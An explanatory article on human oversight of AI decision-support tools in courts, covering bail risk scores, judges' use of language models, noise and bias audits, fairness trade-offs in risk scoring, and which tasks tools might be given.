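# Human oversight of AI in legal decisions: how to combine machine consistency with human judgement

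## What human oversight of AI in legal decisions involves

Human oversight of AI in legal decisions means that software does part of the work on a case while a person makes the final decision and answers for it. That person, the decision-maker, may be a judge, a tribunal member, an arbitrator or an official in a public agency. The software, called a decision support tool, supplies a score, a recommendation, a summary, a flag or a draft.

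Scoring formulas are appealing because they are fast and consistent. Two judges who see the same facts may decide differently, while a formula gives the same answer every time. But a formula uses only the facts that someone has entered, while a judge has both lawyers and the person concerned in the room. Supporters of human oversight hope to combine the formula's consistency with the judge's knowledge.

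*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions that people often confuse: how well the tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided judge, and how its advice affects the judge's decisions. A tool may predict better than judges and still not improve decisions, because judges ignore it or depart from it in the wrong cases. Only a test of judges with and without the tool, such as the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives direct evidence of how the advice affects decisions.

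### A bail hearing

Police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a car. A judge must decide whether he goes home until his trial, and on what conditions. In a county that uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge also receives a sheet with the man's scores. The PSA is a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that scores the chance of events such as a missed court date or a new arrest.

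It uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the present offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The answers earn points towards three outcomes, and the points add up. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are short enough that anyone can do the sum by hand. Suppose the man had a charge pending, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year:

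| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 | not used | 2 | not used |
| Present offence not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hearing missed in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **no violence flag** |

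A year older, he would have had 5 points for a new arrest instead of 7, and a score of 4.

The weights come from old cases. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the developers began with 1,515,051 cases and 960 candidate factors, then kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant had gone free at some point before trial. They had to exclude the rest because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. This creates the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is visible only for some decisions, and the people judges detained may differ from those they released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that the developers estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for measuring how much each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers. The formula excludes race, ethnicity and geography, but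 it uses age, which correlates with race in American criminal data because black defendants tend to be younger.

A score alone is not a recommendation, which is an output that points to a particular decision in a particular case. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each locality must first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore attach different conditions to the same scores of 4 and 5, since how much risk is too much is a policy choice that statistics cannot settle.

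At the hearing, the prosecutor argues for strict conditions. The defence lawyer says the man missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. The points table counts missed hearings but has no row for the reason.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts. They write the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), where *U* stands for relevant facts that the tool lacks and ε for things that sway a judge without telling her much, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. *U* and ε reach the judge in the same way, so it is hard for her to tell them apart. A show of remorse, for example, may be informative or feigned. The decision comes after the prediction and may also reflect aims that no prediction covers, such as deterrence.

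### A civil motion

In the second case, which involves no score, a dismissed employee sues for age discrimination, and the employer moves for summary judgment, asking the court to resolve the suit before trial. The motion comes with deposition transcripts and other evidence, sometimes volumes of it.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI at several points in a discrimination case, Wu reported in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* for the Washington Post. He loads the filings into a tool that produces a timeline, which would take a law clerk half an hour to an hour. He also has it search the evidence for remarks that look discriminatory. Before the hearing, he may ask it for questions to put to counsel or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. Other judges told Wu that they ask such tools to find the controlling authorities on a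 point or to flag claims in the pleadings that existing law does not support. In areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez sometimes has the tool draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome.

Finally, AI can enter a decision by recommending an outcome, such as who should win. Wu's judges said they do not rely on AI for that. In the bail case, the tool mainly provides a recommendation, which the judge receives before deciding. Courts differ on which of these uses they permit. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, for example, has limited its year-long trial of an AI tool to certain civil motions.

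### Two families of tool

The two cases involve different kinds of software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment instruments in use worldwide appear to rest on classical statistics. They could identify only one working instrument that uses advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. The tools in Rodriguez's chambers rest on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce summaries, answers and drafts on request. Some are general products such as ChatGPT. Others, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, connect a model to a database of cases and statutes.

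Much of the best-developed research on judges and machine advice concerns scores, because researchers can compare a prediction with what later happens. A released defendant, for example, either appears in court or does not. A ruling on summary judgment has no comparable outcome to check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about the legal correctness of an opinion and the size of a damages award, and they leave text tools out of their review.

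Findings about scores do not automatically apply to LLMs, because the reviewer's task is different. At the hearing, the judge can check whether the nine inputs are right, but she cannot check whether a 5 is right about this man. A reviewer can often find an error in generated text by checking the source. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one judge relayed a colleague's account of a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. Fabricated citations are the better-known example. LLMs also lack the consistency that makes a formula attractive, since an LLM may answer the same question differently on two occasions, while the same nine inputs always produce the same PSA score.

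An LLM can also take in the whole case file, while the PSA uses only nine facts, so the judge is likely to know less that the tool doesn't (though the file would still lack the hospital story, which was told aloud in court). A score leaves the judge to find her own reasons, whereas a draft ruling already includes them. Judges' frequent overrides of risk scores therefore don't show that they will correct drafts just as often. Some habits, such as trusting a machine too readily, may well appear with both kinds of tool, but that needs testing with each.

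### Reviewing each case and supervising the system

In both examples a person looks at the output before it affects anyone, which is called human-in-the-loop review. Supervising the whole system is a different job. A chief judge or court administrator follows results over many cases and can change the release matrix, restrict the tool to certain matters or switch it off.

Neither job can replace the other. The judge can learn about the hospital at the hearing, but she cannot tell from one case that the scores run too high for everyone under 23. An administrator reviewing three thousand outcomes could see that pattern but would not find out about the hospital.

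Several terms describe what can go right or wrong in the review itself:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Unwanted variation between decisions in cases that are alike | On the same facts, one judge releases the man and her colleague next door detains him |
| Bias | Error that runs in one direction, overall or against a group | A judge overestimates the risk of flight for every defendant without a fixed address |
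| Private information | Facts about the case that the decision-maker has and the tool does not | The reason for the missed hearing |
| Override | A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation | The matrix points to release and the judge orders detention |
| Agreement rate | The share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation | A judge who follows 80 recommendations out of 100 has a rate of 80% |
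| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong | The file shows that a listed conviction belongs to the man's brother, and the judge goes by the score anyway |
| Anchoring | The pull of a number or answer seen early on the judgement formed afterwards | A judge who sees "5 of 6" before opening the file sets stricter conditions than she would have set without it |
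| Rubber-stamping | Approving outputs without the examination that would reveal an error | A judge signs forty draft orders in ten minutes |
| Seeded error test | A check in which decision-makers receive known wrong outputs, to see how many they catch | A court puts ten drafts with a wrong deadline into a training exercise and counts the corrections |

Automation bias and anchoring are easy to confuse. A judge who reads the whole file carefully and finds nothing that contradicts the score may still reach a judgement closer to it than she would have without seeing it. This is anchoring rather than automation bias, which requires that contrary evidence was available to her.

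Oversight can fail in two opposite ways. The decision-maker may follow wrong advice, as when the judge detains the man because someone else's conviction inflated his score. Or she may reject correct advice, as when she detains him because he seemed sullen, although the matrix points to release and he would have returned to court. A remedy for one failure can worsen the other. For example, a judge who distrusts every score will seldom follow a bad one but will also reject many good ones.

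Judges have plenty of bad advice to catch. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, that had values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve. Given one person who went on to miss court or face a new arrest and another who did not, an instrument in that range gives the first a higher score about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss. The agreement rate cannot show how well a judge catches bad advice, because a rate of 95% could come from a good tool and an attentive judge, or from a judge who has stopped reading. A single case cannot settle whether an override was right either, since a man with a high chance of missing court may still appear, and if the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have.

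### How far use has gone in 2026

The best figures for the United States come from Jaitley and colleagues, including Judge Rodriguez. They surveyed a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. Of the respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

The share of judges who report using AI depends on the question. Later in the same survey, 51% of the 110 judges who answered a question about how they use AI chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had already reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Two judges used AI to draft documents filed in cases, five to inform decisions and two to make them. All twelve tools in the survey work with text,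 so a judge who reads a pretrial risk score every morning could truthfully have reported never using any of them.

The margin of error is about nine percentage points, but it accounts only for random sampling error. Nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not reply, and nobody knows whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to respond. The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the country's judges. There is little evidence on them. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that only 10 to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County responded, or about fifteen people. The choice of sample also affects the figure, which reached 100% when the National Center for State Courts surveyed judges already known as early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

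Judges do not always know whether the work they are reviewing was produced with AI. In the American survey, 39.8% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and a few said they did not know whether their staff used it. In Brazil, about half of the judges and court staff who answered a national survey had tried generative AI, though not always at work, according to Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*. Most did not tell colleagues or superiors about it. A judge who believes that a clerk wrote a memo without AI has no reason to check it as machine output.

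Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, found 157 AI projects in 43 courts in November 2025, 128 of them begun in 2024 or 2025. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 56 that generate text such as orders and judgments. Courts could name up to three main aims per project, and they named faster proceedings for 105 projects and more uniform case law for only 16. They had 92 projects in regular use but regularly tracked performance indicators for only 32 of the 157. At least 60 of the tools in use therefore lacked the regular measurement that supervision of a whole system depends on.

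## Measuring the inconsistency and bias the tool is meant to reduce

Before a court buys software to make its decisions more uniform, it should measure how uniform they already are. Otherwise it cannot tell later whether the tool helped, and it may pay to fix a problem it hardly had. Most of this work requires only closed files and existing records, so the court can do it before speaking to a vendor.

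### Auditing decisions for noise

In a noise audit, several decision-makers decide the same files independently, without seeing one another's decisions. A court might take thirty closed sentencing files, remove the outcomes, and give them all to each of its judges, who would work without the tool and with about as much time as they normally have. If five judges give 14, 14, 24, 34 and 34 months on one burglary file, the average is 24 months and the standard deviation, a common measure of how far answers lie from their average, is 10 months. The baseline is the average standard deviation across all the files.

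The audit also shows where the spread in sentences comes from. If one judge's sentences are six months longer than her colleagues' on nearly every file, she is more severe overall, and telling her so may help more than software would. If she is harsh on burglary and lenient on fraud while a colleague does the opposite, their averages may match, and only comparing them file by file reveals the difference. Giving each judge a few of the same files again two months later measures how often she decides the same case differently.

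Paper files leave out the hearing, so an audit based on them cannot capture everything that happens in court. The advantage is that when all the judges read the same papers, private information cannot explain their disagreement.

### Comparing judges through court records

If a court assigns cases at random, its ordinary records can be used to measure some of the inconsistency between judges. Over a few hundred cases, each judge receives much the same mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in outcomes must come from the judges, though small ones may be luck. If each judge decides 400 cases and the court as a whole grants 40% of them, luck alone would put about 95% of judges' grant rates between 35% and 45%.

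American asylum decisions have varied far more than that. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

Grant rates can still understate noise, because two judges who each grant asylum in 40% of cases may grant it to different people. To compare individual decisions, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, matched similar cases among 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing, the magistrate recommends either a personal bond, which lets the person go home without paying, or a secured bond, which requires money first. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers sampled about 1,000 cases and matched each one with a similar case before the same magistrate and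 another before the second magistrate. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates.

Manchanda and colleagues call 55% agreement close to random guessing, but 50% is a doubtful baseline because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases. Two magistrates who each refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time. Agreement of only 55% suggests that refusal rates differ widely between magistrates, or that the sampling changed the mix of cases. The gap between 76% and 55% is safer to rely on than the gap between 55% and 50%.

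Cases that look alike in a database may also have differed in the courtroom. For about 18% of the decisions, no good simple model of the magistrate's decisions could predict the ruling. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced every one to a form error, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. One defendant who had missed court said he had been in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond.

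The researchers then set those cases aside and fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's remaining rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85% of these rulings. Excluding the cases that no tree could fit inflates the trees' accuracy, but the differences between them are still informative. When the charge was family assault and the defendant was 24 or younger with at most one prior warrant, the models of two magistrates predicted opposite rulings in 305 of 326 cases. Each magistrate seems to have a fairly steady policy, and chance determines which magistrate's policy a defendant gets. The study had only the magistrates' own rulings and no correct answers to compare them with, so it cannot show which policy is better.

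### Counting errors by group

A noise audit does not measure bias, since five judges who agree perfectly may all be wrong in the same direction. Measuring bias requires something to compare the decisions with. A benefits agency could have a senior panel re-decide several hundred closed files, then count, for each group, how many of the people entitled to the benefit were refused. Bail decisions can be compared with missed court dates and new arrests, although no one can observe what detained people would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels.

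Counts from small groups are unreliable. If the panel finds four errors in forty files from one group, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, so the difference between that group's 10% and another group's 8% could easily be due to chance. An agency with few such files may have to combine several years of them.

Records can also show signs of unequal treatment when there is no known correct ruling to compare against. For 12 of the 21 magistrates in Harris County, whether the defendant was African American ranked among the fifteen most useful facts for predicting their rulings. This is a reason to examine those magistrates' files, but it does not establish discrimination. Race may be correlated with something missing from the database, and the ranking does not show whether the rulings were more or less favorable to African American defendants.

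### The New York bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how much a tool could improve on unaided judges. The researchers trained a model on past bail cases in New York City to predict whether a released defendant would miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the model used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each focusing on the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then compared the model's ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions.

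Judges' release rate fell much less steeply at the top of the model's risk scale than it would have if they had ranked defendants as the model did. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, while jailing others whom it ranked as much safer. The simulation jails some of the riskier defendants and releases some of the safer ones instead. Manchanda and colleagues give the results as up to 24.7% less crime with no more people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime, along with smaller racial disparities. "Crime" here includes missed court dates. A city could not achieve both reductions in full.

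No judge released or jailed a defendant on the model's advice, so the figures depend on assumptions that have not been tested in a working court. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They also assumed that the model's ranking would decide every case, although real judges can depart from a score. A judge may also have jailed a defendant the model rated low-risk for a reason that a forecast of missed court dates does not cover, such as a threat to a witness.

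The PSA is also a much simpler tool than the New York model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in practice. The simulation is better read as an estimate of how much New York's decisions could have improved than as a forecast of what a court would gain by buying a tool.

### LLMs compared with judges

Comparing an LLM with a judge on sentencing or a point of law requires first deciding what counts as the right answer, because there is no later event, such as a defendant appearing in court, to check against. Recent studies define the right answer in very different ways.

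*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. It tested the models with bare instructions, instructions with examples, and instructions to reason step by step. The benchmark was the judges' average sentence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to that average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can be more accurate than human judges.

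"More accurate" there means closer to the judges' average. Averaging 123 sentences cancels much of the noise but keeps any bias that the judges share. If the average for the rape case were eight years and the right sentence six, a model that always answered eight would get a perfect mark. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and call the average a conservative benchmark, but a model can come closer to the average than individual judges do even if the average is wrong. The test also used only two cases.

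In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used legal precedent as the benchmark. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Versions of the case differed in whether the lower court's ruling fitted precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but their affirmance rates differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges did not mention the defendants' characteristics in their written reasons. Like students in the same experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Attempts to prompt it into behaving more like the judges failed.

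The evidence does not show that judges generally follow their sympathies. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that turned on which state's law applied. They found no sympathy effect, and only weak evidence that the applicable law changed the decisions. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted under the same title, they wrote that even seemingly clear rules left decisions less predictable than they had expected. Posner has since described a choice-of-law test in which judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules without a mistake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But he doubts that this makes the models better judges, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would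 want them on the bench.

Some legal questions have no agreed answer, so Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared patterns across about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. Decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied far less than those by lay people and legal professionals, including judges. But the models did not balance law against fairness as people did. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. All three are older models, so a court should repeat such a test on the version it plans to buy.

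*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern on difficult legal questions. The models' typical answers often fell within the range of human answers but clustered tightly, while people's answers varied widely. On a hard question, that variation may be honest disagreement about what the law requires. A judge who gets the same answer from a model five times could easily assume that an open question is settled.

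Contract disputes offer a rare case in which researchers can know the correct answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. The correct outcome was the one the hidden clause required. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time and a group of 48 lawyers and judges 59%, while six LLMs averaged 88.3%. In a further test of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models were right 87% of the time.

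This is the best evidence here that a model can be right as well as consistent, though reconstructing a clause that the parties wrote may differ from deciding a point they never considered. The errors matter just as much for a court. All six models missed the same five of the 119 contracts. If each model had erred independently at the average rate, the chance of even one contract being missed by all six would have been about one in two thousand. In another test, which asked what price a bottle maker could charge for unsold stock, 81 of 84 runs gave the same wrong answer, the price printed at the front of the contract, although the hidden clause set a different one.

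A model-assisted check found that all five missed clauses reversed the usual commercial or legal arrangement. Across the whole set, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause was conventional and 59.8% when it was not. Lawyers made the same sort of error on the bottle contract, where most of those who answered wrongly chose a common arrangement over the one the parties had agreed. For a court, this means that a second company's model will often fail to catch the first model's errors in the unusual cases where a check is most needed.

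### How much weight a common recommendation deserves

A simple model shows how a tool can reduce noise and still make decisions worse. Suppose every case has a correct sentence. Judges' sentences have a standard deviation of *s* months and miss the correct sentence by *h* months on average (the human bias). The tool misses it by *b* months. Each judge forms her own view and then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the tool's recommendation, so *w* = 0 means she ignores it and *w* = 1 means she adopts it.

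The spread between judges shrinks to (1 − *w*)*s*, because everyone has moved towards the same number. The error they share becomes (1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*. Mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the correct sentence, combines the two:

Mean squared error = [(1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*]² + [(1 − *w*)*s*]²

This example uses *s* = 10 months, as in the burglary file, and assumes that the judges have no bias as a group. The table compares a tool that errs by 4 months with one that errs by 12.

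| Weight on the tool (*w*) | Spread between judges, in months | Mean squared error, tool off by 4 | Mean squared error, tool off by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 57 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 29 | 61 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 15 | 87 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 144 |

Both tools reduce the spread equally, so a court that repeated its noise audit after a year would see the same improvement whether it had bought the good tool or the bad one. If every judge follows the bad tool, they all give the same sentence, but the average error is larger than before.

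With no human bias, the mean squared error is *w*²*b*² + (1 − *w*)²*s*². It is lowest where a small increase in *w* adds as much error from the tool as it removes in noise, which happens when *wb*² = (1 − *w*)*s*². Solving for *w* gives

Best *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *b*²)

The best weight is 100/116, or about 0.86, for the tool that errs by 4 months, and 100/244, or about 0.41, for the tool that errs by 12. In this model, even a tool that is worse than the typical judge should get some weight, because its error replaces part of the judges' noise. It should get more weight when the judges are noisier.

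Human bias changes the result. If developers train a tool on past sentences that were all six months too long, then *h* and *b* are both 6, and giving the tool more weight removes noise but leaves the shared error at six months. A comparison with the judges' average, as in the Haifa study, could not reveal this error.

The model treats all disagreement between judges as noise, although some of it reflects private information, which would be lost along with the noise if every judge moved towards the tool. It applies one weight to every case, while a good judge would rely more on the tool in the kinds of cases it handles well. It also assumes that the tool's errors are always the same size, which isn't true of real tools. Squaring the errors makes one sentence that is 20 months too long count as much as four that are 10 months too long. It also treats a month too many like a month too few,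 which a defendant may not accept. A court can't set *w* directly, because it depends on what judges do with the advice.

The formula also needs *b*, which is harder to measure than *s*. A noise audit gives *s*, but *b* can only be measured against a correct answer, and most legal decisions don't have one. The benefit of a common recommendation is therefore easier to measure than its drawback.

### Why consistency is not fairness

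In a county with 21 magistrates, a severe one affects only the people who come before her, and her severity shows when her rulings are compared with her colleagues'. A tool that overstates the risk of young defendants does so in every courtroom that uses it, and the error doesn't show up as disagreement between judges. Manchanda and colleagues argue, however, that a published formula is easier to inspect and correct than a judge. Changing one line of a points table changes it for every court that uses it, but someone has to find the mistake first.

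Some mistakes are hard to find because they are also in the data used for checking. Suppose 40 of every 100 young men in each of two neighbourhoods commit the same minor offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the second. The records show 20 arrests per 100 young men in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, so a tool trained on them will rate men from the first, or men with the longer arrest records common there, as twice the risk. Testing the tool against later arrests won't expose the error if the patrols stay the same, because those arrests will match its predictions.

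Even with perfect data, people may disagree about what a fair score would be. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe (now equivant). *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

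Northpointe replied that the scores predicted equally well for both races. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants with those scores. A judge could therefore take such a score to mean roughly the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the reason is arithmetic. About 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data had a new arrest. An invented example with a larger gap makes the effect easier to follow. In each of two groups of 100 people, a tool flags some as high risk, catches 60% of those who will have a new arrest, and is right about 60% of the people it flags:

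| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will have one | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50, or 60% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who will not have one | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to receive one as an innocent person in group B. To lower group A's rate of wrongful flags to 10% while correctly flagging the same number of people, the tool could make only 5 wrongful flags in that group. Then 30 of its 35 flags there, or 86%, would be right, and a flag would be more likely to be right in group A than in group B.

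In general, if *p* is the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *c* the share of future arrestees whom the tool catches, then

Rate of wrongful flags = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

When *p* differs between groups, making both *v* and *c* equal across the groups makes their rates of wrongful flags differ. The exceptions, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, are of little practical use. An algorithm that makes fewer errors can reduce the conflict, but as long as it makes some, somebody has to choose which of these measures to equalize.

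Supporters of equal error rates focus on the defendant who would have stayed out of trouble but may go to jail because he was wrongly flagged. He has reason to object that this happens more often to people of his race. Supporters of equal predictive value focus on the judge, who needs a score of 7 to mean the same risk for everyone. Equalising error rates may require a different cut-off for each race, which would probably raise constitutional problems in the United States. Equal predictive value is less reassuring, though, if the arrests used to measure it partly reflect where police patrol.

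The conflict exists even without the tool, because a judge who decides whether to release a defendant is also making a yes-or-no prediction, and the same equation applies to her errors. The baseline should therefore record unaided judges' error rates by group on both measures, as far as the data allow. A court also has to decide which measure matters more before it sees a vendor's results, because a vendor whose tool does well on one of them can truthfully call it fair.

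## Choosing which parts of the decision the tool may do

A court should use its baseline to narrow what it asks a tool to do. If judges disagree because some overlook an expired time limit, software that finds the relevant dates may be enough. If they agree about the risk but not about how much risk justifies detention, better fact-finding won't resolve the disagreement, and they need to settle a policy first.

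### Eight divisions of labour

The table lists the possible tasks by how much influence they give the tool over the outcome, from least to most.

| Task for the tool | What it offers consistency | Main risk | What the person must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work, such as routing and listing cases | Every filing meets the same checklist | A filing goes astray and never reaches a judge | The original filing, and a list of everything the tool turned away |
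| Retrieving law or evidence | Every file gets the same search | The judge never learns what the search missed | The full source, with the means to run her own search |
| Checking a finished human decision for errors | Every draft gets the same check for slips | Judges take less care because they expect the tool to catch mistakes | The passage in question and the rule it seems to break |
| Flagging departures from similar cases | Judges find out when they are outliers | Pressure towards the usual outcome, even when it is wrong | The matched cases and the facts that made them match |
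| Scoring one factor | The same facts give the same score | The score crowds out factors it doesn't cover | The inputs, what the score predicts and how often it is wrong |
| Drafting reasons for an outcome already chosen | Rulings cover the same issues in the same order | Fluent reasons hide a weak decision | Every cited fact and authority, and whether the reasons are really hers |
| Recommending the outcome | Judges move towards a common answer | They all move towards the same error | The evidence for the other outcomes |
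| Deciding routine cases and passing the rest to a person | Like cases get identical treatment | Nobody sees an error, or an unusual case passes as routine | A sample of the decided cases and the rule for passing cases on |

Clerical uses attract the least opposition. TLT's *Agentic AI in the Justice System* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Law Society report on England and Wales, lists checking that filings are complete, routing cases and listing hearings among the uses with the widest support. English judges also use AI to help anonymise judgments. In a speech reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, then Chancellor of the High Court, said that the judge writes the judgment as usual and the tool then suggests changes, which the judge can ignore. By that stage the tool can hardly affect who wins. But a tool that sorts bail applications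 by urgency affects how long people wait in jail, even if the court classes the sorting as administrative.

Search tools can steer a judge without recommending anything. Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division in London, accepted in a lecture that AI might help judges summarise material or find cases already known to exist. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she was more worried that attractive wording from the AI would narrow the judge's own analysis. In a tenancy dispute, a search tool could have the same effect by listing five precedents that all favour the landlord.

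The design aimed most directly at noise is an alert that warns the judge when her proposed decision falls outside the usual range for similar cases. The software finds the past files closest to the present one and works out that range from their outcomes. Suppose 80% of the fifty most similar burglary sentences lie between 12 and 30 months, and she proposes 40. She can open the matched files, see whether her case is worse, and then change the sentence or explain why she is keeping it. The software can match only recorded facts, so it will wrongly flag some decisions that depend on something said in court.

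Such alerts can also keep narrowing the range of sentences. If the system always flags the highest and lowest tenth, and judges respond by moving their sentences towards the middle, next year's range will be narrower and the system will flag sentences that would have passed this year. A court can avoid this by fixing the range in advance, but it would then be writing a sentencing guideline and should debate it as one.

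The table's order for drafting and recommending is open to argument. It ranks drafting as less influential because a judge who has already chosen the outcome is harder to steer. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) reports that Menon finds the case for AI strongest when it acquires information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it formulates reasons. His order makes sense if writing the reasons is part of deciding. A judge who tries to explain why a claim fails may find that she can't, and change her mind. She loses that chance if a tool writes a plausible explanation for her. Birss largely avoided this problem when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him as saying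 that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it.

One product may perform several of these tasks. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, pointed out that legal research software such as Harvey or Legora can also answer the question the judge has to decide. Approving a product "for research" therefore does little to limit how judges use it unless the court also restricts what they may ask it.

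### What a person adds to the tool

In experiments, people and AI working together have, on average, done worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields and compared each combination with whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI. The average gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

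Combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI also reject correct answers. Combining the two also lowered performance on tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

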